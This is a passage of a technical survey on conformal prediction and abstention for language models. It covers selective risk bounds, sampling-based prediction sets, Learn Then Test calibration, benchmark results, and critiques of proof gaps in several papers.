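Raising the similarity threshold can remove false matches but cannot add any, so conformal risk control can limit them too. A person checks a sample of answers, and the user then picks the lowest similarity threshold at which (false matches + 1) / (checked answers + 1) is at or below a chosen limit. The formula in the May 2024 version of the paper appears to count all non-matches instead of false matches, so it would not provide this limit.

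With 4 mistakes in 100 checked answers, the calculation gives 5/101, or just under 5%. Adding this to the error limit means that a system calibrated to a 5% limit on Temporal Sequences is guaranteed a true overall error rate of at most 10%. For TriviaQA, no mistakes in 100 gives 1/101, which adds about 1 percentage point. These additions hold on average over possible samples of checked answers. They are also conservative, since some false matches will be on questions the system declines.

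Checking more answers reduces the part of the addition due to sample size, but not the part due to actual false matches. If 4% of all responses are false matches, the guaranteed limit will stay at least about 4 percentage points above the measured one unless the matching rule is made better or stricter. A stricter rule would reject more correct answers and make the system decline more often.

### Abstention methods from 2026

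Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object to limiting the overall error rate because users can see whether the system has answered and need to know how likely an answer is to be right when it gives one.

Their method first sets the answer rate. For a target of 50%, it takes roughly the median uncertainty score of the calibration questions as the threshold, which doesn't require labels. It then uses labels to calculate a lower bound on the accuracy of the answers given:

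accuracy of answers given ≥ r × (c/n) / (a + 1/(n + 1))

Here a is the target answer rate, c is the number of right answers among n calibration questions, and r is a lower bound on the share of right answers that the system keeps. Suppose the model gets 60 of 99 calibration questions right, and the threshold keeps 50 answers, of which 45 are right. Then r is 45/61, or 74%, and the bound is about 88%, compared with the 90% of kept answers that are right in the calibration set.

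The proof treats c/n as the model's true accuracy, although it is only an estimate. In this example its standard error is about 5 percentage points. If the true accuracy were 55%, the formula's bound would fall to 80%. The result is therefore a reasonable estimate for a large calibration set, but not the finite-sample guarantee that Xu and colleagues describe.

A separately trained classifier computes the score from the token probabilities and three measurements of the model's internal state. The first is how much the feed-forward block at each layer contributes to the representation of the text, since these blocks seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. The other two are how far the representation turns and how closely it aligns with typical representations from questions the model got right.

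On six sets of questions with Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Google, this score's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for average token probability and 0.44 to 0.75 for semantic entropy. The new score had an advantage in this comparison because it was built using 80% of the labeled data. On average, 75% of the answers it gave were correct, the highest share among the methods tested.

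Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit the share of wrong answers among those the model gives. The "alignment" in the title means agreement with a reference answer. They choose K thresholds in advance and calculate the Clopper–Pearson bound at each one, with a permitted failure probability of δ/K. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the limit, they use the one at which the model answers the most questions. If none qualifies, they report the limit as unattainable.

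Dividing δ by the number of thresholds, K, increases the number of error-free answers needed for a threshold to pass. With an error limit of 5% and δ = 5%, a single threshold needs 59, while each of 20 thresholds needs 117. The algorithm printed in the paper leaves out this division and takes its thresholds from the calibration scores themselves, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The proof also assumes that the questions are independent, which is a stronger condition than the exchangeability in the theorem's statement.

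Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before reaching a wrong answer. Davidov and colleagues try to save computation as well as avoid errors by stopping such attempts early. A small network reads the model's internal state after every token and estimates the probability that the final answer will be right. The system abandons the attempt when the estimate falls below a threshold, which represents the value of abstaining, for example by passing the question to a person. The network learns from partial attempts, each labeled with whether the finished answer was right.

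If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns the threshold value, this rule with perfect estimates would do at least as well as always answering or deciding whether to answer based on the question alone. It could do worse than checking once at a later point, because an attempt that looks hopeless early on sometimes reaches the right answer.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, solved 16% of them when it answered everything. When the system abstained on 90% of problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best alternative. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. At this abstention rate, the method saved 92% to 95% of the tokens that would be saved by deciding whether to abstain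 before the model started writing. At a 10% abstention rate, it saved 63% to 86% of them.

The threshold was set to reach a chosen abstention rate, so it does not limit errors. The actual abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. Conformal risk control could limit the overall error rate, which is the share of all attempts that end in a wrong answer. Raising the threshold stops more attempts without changing those that finish, so it cannot add errors. When Phi-3-mini abstains 90% of the time, 36% of the answers it gives are wrong, but its overall error rate is 10% × 36%, or 3.6%, which meets a 5% limit.

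### How often current models guess

Models can also decline to answer without an external threshold. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced the AA-Omniscience benchmark to measure this on difficult factual questions. Its main score penalizes wrong answers, because otherwise models would be rewarded for attempting every question. At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

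The firm also reports a "hallucination rate". Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share on which it guesses instead of declining. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. In September, its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had attributed the gains of Google's Gemini 4 Argon on a broader index partly to fewer hallucinations. In late October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the top score on AA-Omniscience.

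A model that answers more questions correctly does not necessarily guess less. In the November results, GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-most correct answers on the benchmark, after Claude Fable 5.2, but it guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer.

Converting a hallucination rate to an overall error rate or selective risk requires the model's accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. If one answers 59% of the rest incorrectly and abstains on the others, its overall error rate is about 24% and its selective risk about 28%. If the other answers 5% of the rest incorrectly, the figures are 2% and about 3%. A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

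## Limiting errors among the answers given

A system that receives 1,000 questions, answers 100 of them and gets 40 wrong has an overall error rate of 4%. That meets a 5% limit on overall error, but the selective risk, which is the error rate among the answers given, is 40%. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) limits selective risk instead. Its "selective generator" either answers in free text or replies "I don't know".

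### A risk that can rise with the threshold

Raising the threshold increases selective risk if the answers it removes are more accurate than the rest. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 12 of them wrong, and a higher threshold removes 50 answers, 2 of them wrong. The remaining 50 include 10 wrong ones, so the selective risk rises from 12% to 20%.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) turns a limit α on selective risk into a limit on the average of a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and α for a refusal. The average loss is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. This is Chow's decision problem with α as the penalty for refusing. The usual argument for conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises with the threshold, but here a higher threshold can turn a right answer into a refusal, which raises its loss from 0 to α. The paper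 therefore uses a different argument, based on how stable the chosen threshold is when the calibration data change.

Picking the lowest threshold at which the observed selective risk is within the limit can still leave the true risk above it. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested this approach on a related task, in which a model judges which of two summaries people prefer. They used 500 calibration examples and aimed for at least 90% agreement with people. With GPT-4-turbo, a threshold chosen this way met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 runs. Their own method, which uses the binomial bound and passes doubtful cases from cheaper models to stronger ones, was allowed to fail 10% of the time and met the target in 90.8% of runs.

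### Is the binary search sound?

Geifman and El-Yaniv use the binomial bound, but papers differ on what their binary search guarantees. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the search as a valid method, while Jung and colleagues think dividing δ among its steps may be too conservative. *CascadeFilter* (2026) argues that separate bounds aren't enough when a threshold's calibration result decides whether the system uses it. The paper doesn't discuss this search, but its argument gives a reason to doubt the guarantee.

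With 5,000 calibration questions, the search tests 13 thresholds. The errors counted at each threshold determine whether the next one is stricter or more lenient, so the search could reach any of thousands of thresholds. The proof doesn't account for this because it treats the 13 thresholds as fixed in advance.

The gap closes if the true selective risk never rises with the threshold and the search uses a fixed list of thresholds. A threshold is safe if its true risk is within the limit. If the search rejects a safe threshold by chance, it moves to stricter ones, which are also safe. It can therefore first approve an unsafe threshold only on the path it would follow if every decision were right. That path has 13 fixed thresholds, so dividing δ by 13 is enough. If the risk can rise with the threshold, a wrong rejection can lead to unsafe thresholds off this path, and the argument fails. Even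 so, the search may rarely fail in practice. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's six CIFAR-10 runs, the test error was always below the bound.

A second problem is that the algorithm returns the last threshold it tested, even if that threshold failed. Geifman and El-Yaniv's theorem guarantees only that the risk is below the bound the algorithm reports with the threshold, and they warn that this bound can be far from the target when the score ranks answers badly. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) restates the result as a guarantee that the risk is below the target, which is stronger than the original. Returning the last threshold that passed would fix this.

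There are several sound ways to choose the threshold. With a 5% limit and δ = 5%, dividing δ among all 5,000 thresholds means that 225 error-free answers are needed to pass, compared with 109 when dividing it by 13. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes this correction and an alternative, which is to choose the threshold on one set of questions and certify it on another. This needs only 59 error-free answers, as does scanning from the strictest threshold downwards and stopping at the first failure.

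Jung and colleagues justify the scan by saying that selective risk is nearly monotonic. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that the error limit holds even if the risk is uneven, though the scan may then stop early and the system may answer fewer questions. The paper also notes that an earlier version of its method searched all the thresholds without the stopping rule.

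The user also has to fix the error limit in advance. When Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024) let the data determine the limit in an image-labeling test, a bound designed to fail 10% of the time failed 14% of the time (*Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction*).

### Paraphrases marked wrong

Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the reference. Lee and colleagues call the resulting gap between measured and true correctness "metric misalignment". If 10% of a system's answers are wrong and exact match also rejects a third of the right ones, the measured selective risk is 40%. The system then can't certify a 25% limit, however many calibration questions it has.

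They instead define an answer as correct if it entails the reference. If the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", then "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory, is Australia's capital" is correct, but "Australia's capital is in the southeast" is not, because it could be true of another city. Requiring the reference to entail the answer would accept some answers that are true but too vague.

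This rule doesn't penalize extra false details. "Canberra, a city of ten million people, is Australia's capital" counts as correct because it entails the reference. The rule can also reject a correct answer when a question has several. If the question asks for a prime number below 20 and the reference is 7, an answer of 11 counts as wrong.

The human labels in the experiments don't always follow the definition. In one example, the reference answer gives the release date of the film *Benjamin Button* as December 25, 2008, and the model gives only the year. Lee and colleagues present the model's answer as correct, although a year doesn't entail a date. The certified limit therefore applies to errors as the annotators judged them.

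### The guarantee and the role of calibration

In the supervised algorithm, people label whether each generated answer entails its reference. The program then runs Geifman and El-Yaniv's search on these labels, using any confidence score. The intended guarantee is

P(selective risk ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over calibration sets. With ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.02, the values in the main experiments, at least 98% of calibration sets should give a system whose answers are wrong at most 25% of the time. The calibration and test questions have to be independent draws from one source. When no threshold meets ε, the algorithm reports a higher bound, and the guarantee applies to that bound instead.

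Lee and colleagues prove that selective risk never rises with the threshold if the score is perfectly calibrated with respect to entailment, meaning that a fraction t of the answers scored t entail their references. Answers scored t are right less often than those scored higher, so removing them can't lower the overall accuracy. The argument for the binary search over a fixed list also holds with such a score.

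They describe this calibration as sufficient to control selective risk at any level, but if every answer has the same score, the system may have to decline every question. The proof requires only that answers with higher scores are never less likely to be right, which is a weaker condition than perfect calibration.

### Labels for unlabeled answers

Judging entailment by hand takes a lot of work, so the semi-supervised algorithm also uses answers that nobody has judged, though it still needs reference answers for them.

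1. An entailment model scores each generated answer by one minus the probability that it contradicts the reference.
2. A threshold on this score marks answers right or wrong. The program uses the human labels to choose it, so that wrong answers marked right make up at most a share ε_E of the answers, except with a small failure probability. Lee and colleagues treat this as a conformal set of acceptable answers.
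3. The program marks the unlabeled answers with the same threshold.
4. It combines the marks with bounds on the marking errors to limit the true share of wrong answers.

Step 4 uses the identity

share wrong = share marked wrong + share wrong but marked right − share right but marked wrong

For example, if the three shares on the right are at most 20%, at most 3% and at least 2%, then at most 21% of the answers are wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' correction for false matches leaves out the last term, so it would give 23%. The program tries five values of ε_E and keeps the one that gives the lowest bound.

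It then averages this bound with one from the labeled answers alone, weighting each by the number of answers used to compute it. Both bounds hold at once for the same risk, so the smaller one would be just as valid and at least as tight as the average. The proof also has gaps like the one in the binary search. In particular, it bounds the share of right answers marked wrong as if the marking threshold were fixed, although the same labeled answers determined that threshold.

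The algorithm considers two confidence scores, sequence probability and self-consistency. Self-consistency is the average entailment score between the answer and several further samples. The algorithm tries a threshold on each score separately and a rule that requires an answer to pass both, dividing the permitted failure probability among the three. Among the rules that meet the limit, it picks the one with the highest bound, on the assumption that a rule closer to the limit answers more questions.

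### Results on Natural Questions

The experiments used Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Alpaca-7B, an open model from 2023. People labeled 4,595 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7,374 from Alpaca-7B. Four-fifths were for calibration and the rest for testing. The semi-supervised algorithm used three-quarters of the calibration labels, plus 10,000 unlabeled answers.

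The published error rates for the semi-supervised algorithm are 15.9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 6.8% for Alpaca-7B. These appear to be shares of all test questions, although the paper defines the measure as a share of the answers given. The test sets had about 919 and 1,475 questions, and the rates match whole numbers of errors out of those totals, such as 146 of 919 and 101 of 1,475. The table's last column divides the published rate by the answer rate to estimate the error rate among the answers given.

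| Model | Method and score | Answer rate | Published error rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Exact match, sequence probability | 55.0% | 13.4% | 24.4% |
| | Exact match, self-consistency | 53.3% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| | Supervised, self-consistency | 86.0% | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| | Semi-supervised, chosen rule | 73.3% | 15.9% | 21.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Exact match, sequence probability | 15.8% | 3.6% | 22.7% |
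| | Exact match, self-consistency | 25.6% | 5.5% | 21.4% |
| | Supervised, self-consistency | 41.5% | 9.8% | 23.7% |
| | Semi-supervised, chosen rule | 31.7% | 6.8% | 21.6% |

On this reading, the semi-supervised algorithm still met the 25% limit for both models, but by a much smaller margin. The supervised result of 25.7% is slightly over the limit but within sampling error for 790 answers. The denominator explains most of the gap between the limit and the much lower errors on Alpaca-7B, which Lee and colleagues took as a sign of a loose bound. They also report that errors stayed below 25% across 100 random splits, but if those figures use the same denominator, they do not properly test the guarantee.

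In 100 runs with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the exact-match baseline never certified the 25% error limit, whereas the supervised algorithm always did. The baseline failed because exact match counted too many right answers as errors. By the human labels, fewer than 25% of its answers were wrong in each of the table's four rows.

Lee and colleagues say that the semi-supervised algorithm used fewer labels and did about as well as the supervised one. They compare it with the supervised algorithm's average over both scores, which was 75.4% of questions answered for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 29.6% for Alpaca-7B. The supervised algorithm answered considerably more questions with self-consistency alone.

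Choosing the score automatically was useful because neither score was always better. On Natural Questions, the semi-supervised method couldn't certify the limit for either model with sequence probability alone. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and a 15% limit, it answered 86.1% of the SQuAD questions using sequence probability but only 21.6% using self-consistency. It answered 85.0% when the score was chosen automatically.

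### Selecting answers from a batch

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, select which answers in a batch to trust. They call an output aligned if it meets a criterion the user has chosen, such as agreement with a reference. They train a classifier on some of the labeled answers to predict which outputs are aligned, and keep n others for calibration. For m new answers and an error limit α, the method works as follows.

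1. For each new answer, count the wrong calibration answers that score at least as high. Add 1 and divide by n + 1 to get a p-value.
2. Sort the p-values and find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m.
3. Select the answers with the k smallest p-values.

Steps 2 and 3 are the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Suppose there are 50 new answers, the limit on errors among the selected answers is 10%, and 20 of the new answers have p-values of 0.04 or less. Since 0.10 × 20/50 = 0.04, the method can select all 20. A p-value of 0.04 means that about 4% of questions should produce a wrong answer that scores at least as high as this one. In a batch of 50, that is about 2 wrong answers, or 10% of the 20 selected.

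The method limits the average share of wrong answers among those selected, counting the share as zero when it selects none. For a batch of one, this average is the overall error rate, and the rule is the same as in conformal risk control. For large batches with many selected answers, it is close to selective risk, but it can differ greatly from selective risk when selections are rare. If a model is always wrong, the method can meet a 10% limit by selecting nothing from nine batches in ten, although every answer it selects is wrong. Gui and colleagues note that selective risk can't be controlled in that case. Their guarantee is an average over calibration sets, whereas Lee and colleagues' applies to most individual sets.

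The method was tested on TriviaQA and CoQA with OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, using batches of 500 questions. Its classifier combined P(True), semantic entropy and several measures of similarity among 20 sampled answers. Averaged over 500 repetitions, the error stayed within every limit tested. At a 5% limit on TriviaQA, the method selected about half of LLaMA-2's correct answers but almost none of OPT's. Treating P(True) as a calibrated probability led to error above the limits and selected fewer correct answers.

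A few hundred labeled questions were enough for good results. Scores based on word overlap among the samples were the most informative on TriviaQA. That may be partly because the correctness rule also used word overlap. The rule accepted an answer if its ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest shared sequence of words, was at least 0.3.

The method also kept errors within its limits on chest X-ray reports, but selected a smaller share of the acceptable ones. A report counted as acceptable if an automatic labeler found that it matched the radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings, so the guarantee depends on that labeler.

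### What is possible without labels

Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, calibrate on a model's responses alone. They convert each response into a vector of length 1 and measure how closely it points along the same direction as the others. For n responses, the score is

1 − √(Σ cos² θᵢⱼ) / √n

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between responses i and j, and the sum includes the response itself. The score is 0 if all the responses point the same way and highest for a response unrelated to the rest. A conformal threshold then defines a set of typical responses, which contains a new response from the same source with probability at least 1 − α.

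This guarantee concerns how typical a response is. If a model repeats a misconception in nearly every response, the misconception is typical, and the method may exclude a rare correct answer. More generally, the same responses could be right under one answer key and wrong under another. A method that uses only the responses would make the same selection under either key, so it can't guarantee a low error rate under both unless it declines to answer.

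Pang and colleagues also propose an alignment step, which compares responses from past batches with reference answers. This comparison is used to find how strict the typicality filter must be for the kept responses to be better than the batch as a whole, for example by having a lower median error score. New batches need no reference answers. They state a guarantee that this improvement will occur in a new batch with probability at least 1 − α, but most of the kept responses could still be wrong.

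The proof assumes that a batch that passes at one level of strictness also passes at every stricter level. This may not be true, because a stricter filter can remove good responses and keep bad ones. The tests on four question sets, including NQ-Open and AmbigQA, mixed deliberately noisy responses into each batch. Such outliers are probably easier to filter out than a model's own plausible mistakes.

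## Sets of sampled answers that include a correct one

When a system is unsure between two answers, it can return a prediction set containing both rather than decline to answer. Split conformal prediction builds such a set by comparing every possible answer with a threshold, which is impractical for free-form text because the possible answers can't all be listed. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the set from samples instead. The model generates answers one at a time, the system keeps some of them, and a calibrated rule determines when to stop. The aim is for the set to contain at least one admissible answer with a stated probability.

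### How many samples are enough

Suppose each sample is right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that k samples are all wrong is 0.7ᵏ, which is 11.8% for six samples and 8.2% for seven. Seven samples therefore leave less than a 10% chance of having no right answer. For a success probability p and an error limit ε, the number needed is

ln ε / ln(1 − p), rounded up

In practice p is unknown and differs between questions. If half the questions have p = 0.5 and the other half p = 0.1, the average is still 0.3, but seven samples leave 24% of questions without a right answer. To keep the chance of missing a right answer below 10%, the easy questions need four samples, while the hard ones need 22. A good stopping rule should therefore draw more samples when the model seems less likely to have found a right answer.

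### Three thresholds

Quach and colleagues use three scores, each with its own threshold. The first measures how similar two answers are (threshold λ₁), the second rates the quality of a single answer (λ₂), and the third measures confidence that the whole set contains an admissible answer (λ₃).

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality is below λ₂.
3. Discard it if its similarity to any answer already kept is above λ₁.
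4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if confidence in the set is at least λ₃.
5. If the system has not stopped, return to step 1, up to a maximum of 20 samples.

The paper measures an answer's quality by the model's probability for it, with a milder correction for length than dividing by the number of tokens. It measures similarity with ROUGE-L, which is based on shared word sequences. It compares several ways of scoring the set, including the highest quality score in it and the sum of the quality scores.

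Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and writes "Canberra", "Canberra" and "Sydney", with quality scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. If the set score is the sum of the quality scores and λ₃ = 0.7, the system keeps the first answer, discards the second as a duplicate, keeps the third and stops with a set score of 0.8. If the set score is the maximum and λ₃ = 0.4, the system stops after the first answer.

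### Learn Then Test

The remaining task is to set the three thresholds so that the failure rate, the share of questions whose set has no admissible answer, stays within the limit ε. Ordinary conformal prediction calibrates a single threshold. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides a method that works for any number of thresholds and does not require the error rate to rise or fall steadily with them.

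They treat each setting of the thresholds as a hypothesis to test. The null hypothesis is that the setting's true failure rate is above ε. If the setting fails on k of n calibration questions, the p-value is

p = P(a binomial count with n trials and probability ε is at most k)

A small p-value means that so few failures would be unlikely if the null hypothesis were true. With 100 calibration questions and ε = 10%, four failures give a p-value of 2.4% and five give 5.8%. At a permitted failure probability δ of 5%, a single setting passes with four failures but not with five. This test is equivalent to requiring the Clopper–Pearson bound to be at most ε.

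The Bonferroni correction divides δ equally among the settings, which makes the test for each setting strict when there are three thresholds. Ten values for each threshold make 1,000 settings, so each p-value has to be at most 0.005%. With 100 questions, only a setting with no failures can meet that limit.

A scan that stops at the first failure avoids the division, but its order must be fixed in advance. Values of a single threshold run naturally from strictest to most lenient, but combinations of three thresholds have no natural order. Quach and colleagues therefore use part of the labeled calibration data to choose one. They keep the settings that no other setting beats on both failure rate and efficiency, and rank them from most to least likely to pass. They then run the tests on the rest of the data.

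Several settings may pass, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all of them are within the limit. The user can therefore pick any one, even after comparing them on the same data. Quach and colleagues pick the setting with the lowest combination of average set size and wasted sampling, which they measure as the share of samples drawn after the first admissible one.

### The guarantee

The result is a guarantee with two levels:

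P( P(the set contains an admissible answer | calibration data) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over new questions and the outer one is over calibration sets. With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, at least 95% of calibration sets give thresholds that produce a set of sampled answers with an admissible one for at least 90% of new questions. The questions must again be independent draws from one source, which rules out later turns of a conversation because they depend on earlier ones. The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average over questions and may not hold for a particular kind of question.

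If no setting passes, the method returns no thresholds. A classifier could fall back on returning every label, but text has no useful equivalent, so the system has to decline the whole task or the user has to accept a higher ε. More calibration data can help if the best setting narrowly failed, but not if 20 samples include an admissible answer for only 80% of questions and the user wants 90%, because the method cannot return an answer that was never sampled. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) also points out this limit on coverage.

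### Three experiments

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with small models by current standards.

| Task | Model | An output is admissible if |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | Image encoder with GPT-2 small | An automatic labeler assigns it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL, about 3 billion parameters | Its ROUGE-L score against a human summary is at least 0.35 |
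| TriviaQA | LLaMA-13B | It exactly matches a reference answer, ignoring articles, capitals and punctuation |

Each experiment used a δ of 5% and was repeated with 100 random splits of the data. On TriviaQA, each split used about 4,400 questions for calibration and 10,300 for testing. The average failure rate did not exceed ε on any task and was often close to it. This supports the method, although an average within the limit does not directly show that 95% of individual calibration sets met it.

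The baseline drew a fixed number of samples and kept them all. On TriviaQA, stopping by the highest or summed likelihood gave sets less than half as large as the baseline's on average, across achievable, nontrivial error limits. For X-ray reports and summaries, counting samples gave sets of competitive size, but the highest-likelihood rule mostly wasted fewer samples.

The TriviaQA result reflects both the stopping rule and the rejection of samples, because the baseline also kept duplicates, which are common among short answers. Quach and colleagues tried a version that decided when to stop by counting samples but still rejected some of them. Its sets were about as small as those of the likelihood rules, so rejection seems to explain much of the reduction in set size. The likelihood-based stopping rules mainly reduced the number of samples drawn.

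### What counts as admissible

As with abstention, Quach and colleagues' guarantee still holds if the correctness rule is too strict, as exact match on TriviaQA roughly is. But the sets get larger, because the system keeps sampling after it has a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference.

One of the paper's news examples shows how serious that drawback can be. The first sampled summary reported that part of a boat found off Oregon was believed to come from the 2011 Japanese tsunami, and that biologists considered the environmental threat small. The nineteenth reported the same things in slightly different words. The rule rejected the first and accepted the nineteenth, and the final set had eight summaries.

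The rule for X-ray reports can also be too lenient. In another example, the system stopped at the third report, which matched the radiologist's on all 14 labels but put scarring in the wrong lung. The labels do not distinguish left from right, so the rule accepted it.

### Likelihood as a score

A model's likelihood for a free-text answer is a poor estimate of the chance that the answer is right. In the paper's examples, an inadmissible summary of an article about prostate cancer scored 0.91, while an admissible one scored 0.51. With a target of 30% coverage, the calibrated threshold for the summed score was 0.00028 for X-ray reports and 1.02 for news summaries. Neither is a sensible estimate of a 30% chance, and 1.02 cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1.

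This does not affect the guarantee, because Learn Then Test only counts failures. The score is useful as long as it tends to be higher for sets that contain an admissible answer. The system can then stop early on easy questions and draw more samples on hard ones.

### Selecting sentences

The first procedure does not identify which parts of a long text are correct, so Quach and colleagues add a second. It splits the sampled texts into sentences and keeps those that score above a further confidence threshold. For a chosen limit α, the kept sentences are all correct with probability at least 1 − α, except in a fraction δ of calibration sets. This guarantee and the earlier one hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ. In the X-ray example with the misplaced scarring, the procedure kept several sentences that agreed with the radiologist and left out the one about scarring. Later methods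 for removing doubtful claims develop this idea for single answers.

### Sets without token probabilities

Quach and colleagues' likelihood scores require token probabilities, which some companies do not provide. Without them, answers can be ranked by how often they appear in repeated samples. Conformal prediction only needs a ranking, and a few dozen samples can give a rough one. Estimating each answer's probability precisely would take many more samples. In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) calculate that a margin of error of 1 percentage point at 95% confidence would require 9,604.

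Frequencies from so few samples produce many ties. Su and colleagues break these ties by adding a penalty when the samples for a question are varied and a bonus when an answer resembles the most frequent one. They choose the weights of these terms on a validation set and then apply ordinary split conformal prediction. A calibration question whose reference answer never appears among the samples gets an infinite score.

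With Llama-2-13B, their sets were usually slightly smaller than those of conformal language modeling.

| Questions and coverage | Average set size, frequency-based score | Average set size, conformal language modeling |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 80% | 2.19 | 2.29 |
| TriviaQA, 70% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| WebQuestions, 65% | 5.33 | 4.54 |
| WebQuestions, 55% | 1.60 | 1.81 |

*ConU* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) groups the sampled answers by meaning before counting them. An answer's confidence is the average of the share of samples with the same meaning and a frequency-weighted measure of its similarity to the other groups. Each calibration question's score comes from the sampled answer most similar to the reference among those that match it in meaning. A single conformal threshold then selects answers from ten samples.

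They tested seven models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-3-70B, on four sets of general and medical questions. At an error limit of 10%, coverage was at least 90% in all 28 combinations. The average size of the answer sets ranged from 1.03 for LLaMA-3-70B on TriviaQA to 4.28 for LLaMA-2-7B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. These figures depend on the assumption that at least one of the ten sampled answers is correct, so they do not show 90% coverage of all the questions a user might ask.

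### Calibrating one step at a time

Two other designs avoid the search over three thresholds. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (2024) calibrates the number of samples first and then each filter in turn, using ordinary conformal prediction each time. An admissible answer must pass every step, so the probabilities multiply. If sampling finds one 95% of the time and two filters each keep one 98% of the time, the final coverage is about 91%.

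In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) instead predict how many samples a question will need. For each calibration question, they sample up to 25 answers and record the position K of the first admissible one, or 26 if there is none. A separately trained predictor uses only the question to estimate the probability p̂ that a sample will be admissible. The formula from the toy calculation, ln α / ln(1 − p̂), then gives a first estimate of the number of samples needed.

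Since p̂ is only an estimate, the system corrects the estimated number of samples with conformal prediction. The score of a calibration question is how far this number fell short of K, or zero if it didn't. For each new question, the system adds the conformal threshold for these scores to the estimated number. For example, with α = 10%, a question with p̂ = 0.3 has an estimate of seven samples. If the threshold is two, the system draws nine. If the total is above 25, it declines the question.

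This lets the method abstain on some questions and answer others, whereas conformal language modeling finds thresholds for all questions or for none. Shahrokhi and colleagues compared the two using GPT-4o mini on MATH, a set of competition problems. Drawing 25 samples per problem produced at least one correct answer about 85% of the time. Conformal language modeling found no valid setting at error limits below 20%, and found one in every trial only at limits of 25% or higher. The newer method also returned sets at stricter limits.

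The newer guarantee counts a declined question as covered, which complicates the comparison. At an error limit of about 10%, the better of its two versions returned a set containing a correct answer for at least 45% of the questions on TriviaQA and two sets of mathematics problems. At looser limits, where neither method abstained much, the set sizes were similar. The newer method can request all its samples at once, but it doesn't inspect them, so it cannot stop early when the first few agree.

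Work from 2026 has mostly kept the sampled set and changed the score or the threshold. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) scores answers using the model's internal representations. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) argue that one threshold for all questions gives hard questions too little coverage and easy ones too much. They fit a threshold that varies with features of the prompt and is looser for hard prompts, so the system keeps more samples for those prompts.

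### What a reader can do with a set

A user given a set of answers must still choose among them. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, object that a set gives no measure of how credible each member is, so it does not determine what a rational user should do. For example, a doctor assessing a skin condition from a photograph can use a calibrated probability of melanoma to weigh the chance of the disease against the harm of missing it. A set that lists melanoma and psoriasis has the same contents whether the chance of melanoma is 40% or 4%. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that sets are optimal for people who want the best result in the worst case, but not everyone has that aim. They add that researchers sometimes misread the coverage guarantee as applying to the individual case, even in published papers.

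Experiments suggest that people can still benefit from sets. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 450 paid participants did one of three classification tasks with no set, a fixed-size set or a conformal set. People given conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people given fixed-size sets with the same coverage. Conformal sets were smaller on average, and their size indicated how uncertain the model was. People responded fastest with conformal sets on two of the tasks and with no set on the third.

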